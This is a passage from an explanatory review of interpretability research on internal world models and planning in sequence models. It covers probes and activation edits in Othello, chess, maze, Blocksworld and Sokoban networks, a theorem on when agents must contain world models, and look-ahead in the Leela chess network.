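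In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. The earlier linear probes had been trained to detect whether it was black or white. Since the players alternate, a linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading on every turn. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

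Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this board. In 1,000 positions, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar average of 0.10 errors just by adding the probe's direction to the activations.

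However, the model seems to combine its internal board with shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average.

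The training data also affect how accurately probes can recover the board from a model's activations. For a model trained on about 110,000 championship games, the best two-layer probes were wrong on 9.4% of squares, a higher error rate than for the model trained on random games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared the two models using stricter tests, such as whether two openings that lead to the same position produce the same predictions. The model trained on random games again did better, recovering more of the game's structure.

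None of this required look-ahead. The recorded moves were random, so looking ahead would not have helped the model predict them.

### Raising a chess model's estimate of skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the text of 16 million online chess games between people, one character at a time. The larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Unlike Leela, which receives the board as input, it had to reconstruct the position from the moves. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

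Karvonen then deleted from the model's internal board a piece that the model was about to move. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The model had never received a rating, but strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating their skill helps to predict the next move.

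To change this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He added the resulting vector to the model's activations to raise the estimated skill, or subtracted it to lower the estimate. The table gives the win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, with a draw counted as half a win:

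| Model | Start of game | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | After 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Raising the model's estimate of player skill improved its play only a little from the normal starting position but a great deal after random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more of it. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skilled. MemoryDT may also have predicted weaker play after Bloom forced it to make an unusual move. There was less room for improvement from the normal start, perhaps because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the model's own level.

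Adding the skill vector is much like conditioning a Decision Transformer on a higher return. Both steer the model toward imitating a particular kind of recorded player, and neither improves play much if the model already imitates the best players it can. But a rating summarises many games, so a single lucky win barely affects it. Conditioning on high skill should therefore be less likely than conditioning on a high return to select bad gambles that happened to succeed.

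The skill vector is also the same in every position, so it cannot itself work out a good move. It must bring out an ability the network already has. That ability might include some look-ahead, or it might only be recognising which moves strong players make in similar positions. The win rates don't distinguish the two.

### How a transformer stores a maze

A planner needs to represent which moves are possible and where they lead, as well as the current position. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in two six-layer transformers. The input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and target. The model must then write the shortest path. The training mazes had no loops, so each had a single solution.

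The two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. They differ mainly in how they represent token order. Stan uses a separate learned vector for each position in the input, while Terry uses a method based on the distance between tokens.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. To find out how the models store the result, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after this layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few "features" chosen from a large set. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. The team then identified the features that best predicted whether each connection was present.

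Terry uses one feature for each connection, while Stan combines a feature for the connection with a general one that appears at every semicolon. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed, since a single probe direction would also disturb the general feature.

Spies and colleagues added a connection to the internal map by switching on that connection's feature at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. A successful edit made the model write the correct path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

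Every attempt to remove a connection in Stan failed because each test started from a maze with an extra connection. This made the input longer than any Stan had seen in training, and Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit, so these failures are not evidence about how it uses its map. Adding a connection directly to the activations kept the input at its usual length and worked in 35% of cases.

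As in the test with a new wall in the plus-shaped grid, changing the map changes the route, which would not happen if the route were memorised. But the team did not trace how the later layers turn the map into a path. In a maze without loops, a network could find the path by repeatedly eliminating dead ends, without comparing complete routes. That method alone is a weaker explanation when an added connection creates a second, shorter route.

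### Having a map and finding a route

The mazes in that study fitted on a 7-by-7 grid. On larger ones, the usual training method works badly. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, compared ordinary next-step training with a method that hides a random share of the sequence and has the model predict the missing tokens from the rest. That share varies from almost nothing to almost everything, so the model often has to predict cells far along the path. Both kinds of model had 8 million parameters, trained on 100,000 mazes and wrote their answers one step at a time. The table shows how often the whole path was correct on new mazes:

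| Maze size | Next-step training | Multi-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 × 10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15 × 15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20 × 20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30 × 30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

The two models also differed in architecture. The multi-step model used half of its layers to read the input and half to produce the answer, whereas the next-step model had a single stack of layers. But when Nolte and colleagues trained the divided architecture on next-step prediction in 10-by-10 mazes, it did worse than the single stack, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

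A more likely cause is that next-step training rewards shortcuts. During training, the model's input includes the correct path so far. In a corridor, the next cell is the one neighbour that the path has not yet visited, so the model can predict it without considering the target. It needs the target only at junctions. This shortcut does not work for predicting a hidden cell twenty steps ahead.

A second set of mazes, with randomly placed walls and often several possible routes, gave similar results. The small multi-step model solved 85.5% of the 30-by-30 mazes. In previously published results, a 175-million-parameter model with next-step training solved 19.3%, or 70.2% when its training data also included the steps of a search algorithm.

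The Decision Transformer also learns to predict the next action after seeing the correct earlier ones, so it may be able to use similar shortcuts. A model that fails on a large maze may still have an internal map, though. Nolte and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had decoded an entire maze from the activations of a model with ordinary next-step training.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) found a similar gap between following the rules and reaching a goal. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-9B on plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time, and for a simplified delivery problem. Linear probes could then distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, but they recovered the state only partly. In Blocksworld, they could tell whether the robot's hand was empty,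 but were much less accurate about which block was on top of which.

The team used three kinds of training plan. Some were random walks, with the final state labelled as the goal. Others were random walks that never returned to an earlier state, and the rest came from a conventional planning program. For Blocksworld, the results were:

| Training plans | All valid actions rated more likely than invalid ones | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
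|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 36% | 99% | 53% | 0% |
| Planning program | 9% | 100% | 59% | 6% |

Probes could read validity from the model's activations, so the 9% in the last row does not mean that the model failed to learn the rules. Training on efficient plans does not push a model to give much probability to legal but useless moves.

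The model trained on ordinary random walks did best at rating valid actions above invalid ones. On problems with six blocks, 72% of its plans contained only valid moves, but none reached the goal. Emami and colleagues suspect that these short random walks were the least like the larger test problems. They did not edit the activations, so they cannot say whether any of the models used the information the probes found.

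### When an agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have a world model. It defines the term more narrowly than the Othello research does, as a model that predicts how likely each action is to lead to each next state, so a record of the current board would not count.

Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and sees the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, any of which the agent can reach from any other, and its rules stay the same. The agent must cope with goals that consist of up to n subgoals in order, and with choices between such sequences. It must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, which is a regret bound with failure rate δ. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can then work out an estimate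 P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.8 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.03 when n is 401. When n is large and δ is small, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs a more accurate model for longer goals.

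In the proof, an observer uses an agent's choices to estimate the probability that an action has a given result. Suppose an action opens a door 80% of the time. The observer asks the agent to try it 100 times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these with its first move. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is well below 80 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The observer can estimate the probability by raising k until the agent's choice switches.

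The formula gives no useful limit for single-step goals (n = 1). Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next move even though its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two results would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. However, the goals must refer to the true state of the environment. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need a world model. For example, if every state looks the same, the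 agent could be optimal at such goals without one.

A Decision Transformer trained on one task does not meet the theorem's premises. Its only instruction is a target return, which cannot specify "reach the crossing, then the south end" or a choice between two such sequences. The simulated robots also have continuous states, while the theorem assumes a finite number. Good performance on a single task also requires much less information. In the plus-shaped grid, the best moves from the west end are the same whether the south arm is two cells long or twenty, so those moves cannot reveal its length.

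Models that receive goals come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But the Decision Transformers that Ghugare and colleagues tested received one goal at a time, and often failed when the start and goal had not occurred together in training. Kobayashi and colleagues' models completed sequences of subgoals, but only while something outside the original model supplied each subgoal in turn. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that any of these models contains a world model, though they may still contain one, since a network may learn more than its task requires.

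Richens and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan, even when the agent meets the premises. An agent could instead look up its actions in an enormous precomputed table that lists the best action for every goal and history. An observer could still extract an accurate world model by querying the table.

A planner needs some kind of map for most tasks, because it cannot predict where a route leads without information about how its moves change the state. But a model can use the same map only to rule out illegal moves, as the Othello model does, without comparing where the legal ones lead.

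## A Sokoban network that forms and revises plans

Researchers have observed a Sokoban-playing network form a route and then replace it with a better one. They can read the planned route from the network's activations before it moves, and change where it goes by editing those activations. The network learned by playing for rewards, not from recorded games, and it is not return-conditioned, so these findings are limited evidence about Decision Transformers.

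### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a small walled grid, usually with four boxes to push onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In this version of the game, the network gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step.

Guez and colleagues developed the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is a stack of grids with the same shape as the board. Each square of the board has its own set of numbers in the memory, and every update mixes a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If iₜ is the encoded view of the board at step t and sₜ is the memory afterwards, then

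sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

where f is one tick. The network therefore gets nine layers of calculation per move, and it carries the result over to the next move. A small output network turns the memory into a choice of move and an estimate of the return.

The DRC has no component built to predict the next board, and no outside program searches on its behalf. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks, some of which have a structure that copies a planning method. The table shows how many new levels each one solved:

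| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The levels differ every time, so the DRC could not have memorised its solutions. Even the ResNet, which has no memory between moves, did nearly as well in the end.

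### Why the network paces

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and studied how it uses extra time. In a "thinking step", the network receives the same board again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

The extra thinking time seems to prevent greedy pushes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. Levels with longer optimal solutions tended to need more thinking steps.

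Left to itself, the network often walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. This costs points, so training should have removed it unless it brought some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the circles give the network time to finish its plan, and they tested this in several ways on thousands of such circles:

- Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage.
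- Giving the network six thinking steps first eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
- When the team replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- The team trained new versions that could also stand still. The cheaper standing still was, the more often they did it, while the total time spent on circling and standing still stayed about the same.

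These results are strong evidence that the network uses the time it spends pacing. They don't show that it keeps track of its own pacing, and a probe for whether it was circling did poorly. Training may simply have favoured waiting in positions where the plan is still unfinished.

### A plan made of arrows

Since learned heuristics could also explain an improvement with extra time, Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in another DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of information about individual squares, and defined two labels for each one:

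- the direction in which the agent will next enter the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the network does in the rest of the episode, so a probe that predicts them is predicting the network's future behaviour.

The probes were linear and most of them read the activations for just one square. The control probes received the raw board instead. The scores below are averages over the five possible answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the activations come from the second layer:

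| What the probe receives | Direction the agent enters | Direction a box leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The raw-board probes are a weak control because their input excludes the rest of the level. But the probe on the network's activations also gets input from only one square, and with 160 parameters it is far too simple to compute a route. The network must therefore have brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square and turned it into a direction. The directions also became easier to decode during training, mostly early on, so they are not just a by-product of the architecture. The network began to benefit from thinking steps in the same period.

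Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". If it did, a probe should be able to read the action the network will take several steps later. They trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the action up to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

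The plan therefore seems to resemble a map with arrows that show where each box will go, but not when. If two boxes both have routes, the map doesn't show which one the agent will push first, so a linear probe can't easily predict what the agent will do in five steps. The small advantage over the raw board may come from partial clues in the arrows. The network could still store a list of future moves in some nonlinear code, but the arrows explain the results without one.

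A researcher who had probed only for the action n steps ahead might have concluded that the network barely planned, and researchers could miss plans in other models the same way.

### Routes that change before the first push

To watch the plan develop, Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps (15 ticks) and applied the probes after every tick. Across 1,000 episodes, the decoded arrows predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better as the ticks passed.

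The network appears to build its routes by bidirectional search. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, often for several boxes in the same tick. This method suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are obvious, and a convolutional network can extend every route at once.

Some routes appeared and then disappeared. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going through a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box that way would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route for the first box instead. In other levels, the arrows first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed a different target for one of them.

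Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step, the change that would distinguish a planner from a TD learner in the plus-shaped grid. In all five examples they present, the arrows moved to another route over the next few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. The old route still worked in those levels, so the network may stop searching once it has a complete route.

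These examples are hand-picked and mostly come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. A more systematic test used levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor had length 2 and three when it had length 14. A search backward from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor, and in the examples with the longest corridors the arrows did spread from that end.

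### Steering with arrows

To test whether the network uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

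They ran the test on 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. As a control, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes:

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

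The trained directions worked far better than random ones in every layer, although the advantage was smallest for boxes in the first layer. Results varied greatly between random directions, especially for the agent's route. The near-perfect scores for the agent's route depend partly on the "never" edits, which close the short route. Without them, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes'.

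Another experiment, on 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, bears on whether the network evaluates its plans. The network solved none of these levels without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues added an arrow to the target square at the mouth of the corridor, indicating that the agent would step through it, but didn't edit the squares of the nearby box. With this edit in the second layer, the network often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

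The edit therefore changed what the network did with a box that the edit did not directly involve. The most likely explanation is that the network checks its planned steps against its planned pushes and drops a push that interferes with those steps. This is better evidence of evaluation than the vanishing arrows, because the experimenters created the conflict themselves.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels instead of hand-made ones. They tried to change individual moves at many points in the game. Editing a box's arrow changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

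The corresponding figures for the agent's own arrows were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network seems to plan mainly the boxes' movements and fit the agent's steps around them. When the team stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better route, so it can revise a plan.

### How the network draws a route

Probes can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process through the weights of the DRC from the 2024 study. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid of activations covering the board. In some channels, which the team calls path channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right or up. These channels can be read without a probe.

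Some path channels cover about the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the network store two routes that cross the same square in different directions at different times. After the first box passes that square, the second route moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The network builds a route in four stages:

1. **Start.** Weights that read the board switch on a few squares beside the agent, the boxes and the targets.
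2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called convolution kernels, copy activation from each square to the next one along the route. Some kernels work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route take over.
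4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

A simplified version of the second stage, for the channel that represents pushes to the right, is

new(x) = old(x) + w₁ old(x − 1) + w₂ old(x + 1)

where x is a square's position in a row, and w₁ and w₂ are positive weights. A box pushed right off square x − 1 lands on square x, so the w₁ term extends the route forward. The w₂ term extends it backward.

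Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 5. The box needs four pushes, from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the channel starts out active on squares 1 and 4, a single update activates squares 2 and 3, joining the two halves of the path. The update also spreads to square 5, where no push is needed, and the network cancels this with a negative signal from channels that mark the targets. The kernels therefore encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model.

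The team tested the fourth stage on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, then one gained a slight lead and suppressed the other. When the team removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### Whether this counts as evaluation

Researchers disagree about whether to call this process search. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, value each one and pick the best. They could not find activations that encoded the value of a particular plan. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The later study is more favourable to calling the process search. It compares the path channels to a Q-function, since obstacles lower a route's activation and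 the network takes the route with the strongest activation.

There is good evidence that the network checks whether a route works, but little evidence that it compares how much different routes are worth. This distinction makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile. The network abandons routes that are blocked or conflict with other parts of the plan, which meets the second of Bush and colleagues' three conditions in a modest sense. But the path channels do not record a route's length, even though each step loses points. The network favors short routes because their two halves meet sooner.

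In Sokoban this is usually enough, because every target is worth the same. In the plus-shaped grid, a network that worked only this way would go to the side door, the nearest exit, and miss the larger reward at the east end. A return-conditioned planner would have to compare the rewards from different routes, and the Sokoban results do not show that a network learns to do this.

### How much of the network this explains

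Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial. They classify 59 of the 96 channels as path channels and another 16 as marking objects or the next move. They found no clear pattern in the remaining 21.

To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting them recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the larger number of path channels. The other channels also contribute something that the account of path channels leaves out.

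Editing the path channels directly also controlled the network better than using the earlier probes. Success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for the boxes' movements, and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's. The team thinks the probes had picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent's channels matter only when it is not pushing a box, but the test included moments when it was, which would explain why the success rate for its movements is still low.

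The account also implies that strengthening the extension kernels should help the network sustain longer routes. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are short. When the team multiplied these kernels by 1.4, the network sustained longer routes and solved a 40-by-40 level. The team found the same kinds of kernel, and the same competition between directions, in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

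### AI agents repeat the study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used the Sokoban research to test AI systems as scientists. Du and Chung gave six AI agents a trained network, the game and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had no internet access and did not receive Bush and colleagues' paper. Du and Chung had divided that paper's results into 11 findings.

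Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They did best at finding suitable things to probe for, and less well at explaining how the plans develop and at steering the network. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems with the same amount of time for experiments recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings. Du and Chung think many of these systems' later experiments failed because the systems had chosen unsuitable things to probe for at the start.

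This gives some support to the original findings, since different investigators reached most of them from the network itself. The replication is not fully independent, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the Sokoban paper was already public in 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. However, agents working from memory would probably have reported bidirectional search, which the Sokoban paper's abstract mentions prominently.

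Taufeeque and colleagues provide stronger support, because they found similar arrows in a network they had trained themselves. Their studies also share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, with the original study.

### What might carry over to a Decision Transformer

The DRC differs from a Decision Transformer in at least three ways that could matter. It has a memory that it updates over time, its activations are laid out like the board, and it learned from the results of its own actions.

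The memory does not seem essential for forming a plan. Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, which carries no memory from one move to the next. The arrows for boxes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent up to about the sixteenth. The network therefore appears to refine its plan from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Steering also worked, and was very successful in the first block.

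Taufeeque and colleagues also found arrows in their own ResNet, where a probe on all the layers together scored 84.5% for the boxes. As expected, the ResNet's plan did not improve with extra steps on the same level. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. A single pass through a network can evidently produce a plan, but it helps if the network can keep working on it.

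This is the most encouraging result for anyone looking for plans in a Decision Transformer, which also makes only one pass per action. However, the standard Decision Transformer for robot tasks has three layers. These are not directly comparable with ResNet layers, because attention can connect distant tokens in one step while a convolution mostly passes information between neighbouring squares. Even so, three layers allow few sequential steps for planning a route, finding a fault in it and planning another.

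The importance of the board-like layout is harder to judge because the ResNet has it too, as does the DRC that Bush and colleagues trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. That experiment varies the game but not the layout, and its results are much less clear. Probes for the agent's whole future route found little, but probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the squares they decoded often formed a path to a nearby pill or a ghost that the agent could eat.

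Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and report no steering for this game. They could not tell whether the network stored the direction of each step or only the squares it would visit. The plans had no fixed length, so a 16-step limit probably matches them only roughly. Some form of planning may well occur outside Sokoban, but the clear arrows could depend on a puzzle whose solution is a set of routes across a grid.

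A Decision Transformer for robot control receives each state as a single token, without separate tokens for different parts of the surroundings. If it made plans, researchers would have to guess their format from scratch. Plans are easier to look for in transformers with one token per square, like the Leela chess network.

None of these experiments tests the effect of learning by trial and error. The DRC, the ResNet and the Mini PacMan network all learned from rewards for their own play. A Sokoban network that pushes a box too early loses points, so its training favours finishing the plan first. A Decision Transformer's training penalises it only for predicting an action that differs from the recorded one. If the recordings came from the Sokoban network, a Decision Transformer might learn to pace because the recorded agent paces, whether or not the Decision Transformer used the time to plan.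 Such recordings would still help researchers test for planning in a Decision Transformer, because they could read the Sokoban network's plan behind each recorded move and check whether the Decision Transformer had formed it too.

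## Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

Unlike the Sokoban network, the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned by imitation. It is a transformer trained to reproduce the decisions of a search program, and it chooses each move in a single pass. It resembles a Decision Transformer in being a transformer trained by imitation, although it takes no target return. Leela is therefore an example of what supervised imitation of a planner can produce. In some difficult positions, it represents the move it would play on its following turn and uses that information to choose its current move.

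### Learning from a search

Leela receives the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. The version that Jenner and colleagues examined has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. To score a move, it combines the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Researchers looking for a future move inside the network can therefore start with the activations of that move's two squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this square-by-square design, with attention that adapts to the position, added over 100 points to the full engine's Elo rating (the standard scale of chess strength).

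The training data come from games that the full engine plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations. It spends more visits on moves that the current network rates highly or that lead to better predicted outcomes. A new network then learns to reproduce the share of visits that each move received. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m and p(m) is the probability the network gives it, the loss for one position is

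−Σ (N(m) / total visits) × log p(m)

If the search visits one move 700 times, a second 200 times and a third 100 times, the network is trained to output 70%, 20% and 10% for those moves. A Decision Transformer trained on the same game would learn only from the move the engine played, so Leela gets more information from each position. A second output, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game.

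The network's strength does not show whether it only recognises promising patterns or performs part of the search internally. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had already trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, using 10 million games with 15 billion Stockfish annotations. They compared training on the value of a position, the value of each legal move, and the engine's chosen move (behaviour cloning).

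The choice of training target affects where the moves are compared. A network that estimates values needs a program to try every legal move and pick the one with the highest estimate, which amounts to a search one move deep. A cloning network, like Leela's policy, has to do any comparing in its single pass. The largest models predicted the values of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues report a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. At either rating, it played far too well in new positions to have memorised its moves, but it was not a perfect copy of Stockfish.

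### One puzzle, three moves

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn captures it. The capture opens the h-file, a column at the edge of the board, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because it allows this checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the knight moves first and the rook moves third.

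The team started with 900,000 puzzles and looked for ones that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one clear line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

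For activation patching, the team made a second board for each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. From the possible changes, they chose one that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the small network. In the example, the change is on h6, where a piece would block the rook's path up the h-file. They ran Leela on both boards and copied one square's activations at one layer from the altered board's run into the original board's run.

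They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Copying the activations of the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. Copying that square's activations lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

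The important square was the altered square in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the last layers, which the network uses to produce its answer. The copied activations came from a board on which the winning line fails. The square h4 therefore seems to carry information about whether the rook move would work, and that information affects whether Leela plays the knight move.

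Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) carries much of this information back. It often attends from the first move's landing square to the third's, and in 29.8% of puzzles the weight between those squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

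Other heads appear to compute what a piece could do after the third move. The team identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move was a rook to h4, for example, they blocked the information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from. In puzzles with more than three moves, such edits lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The same edit had little effect in the heads for other pieces or on a random square. This is the closest the study comes to showing that the network predicts the consequences of a future move.

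Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ M h(g) + c

and picks the square with the highest score. Here h(y) is the activation vector for square y, h(g) is the vector for the first move's landing square, M is a learned matrix and c is a constant. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

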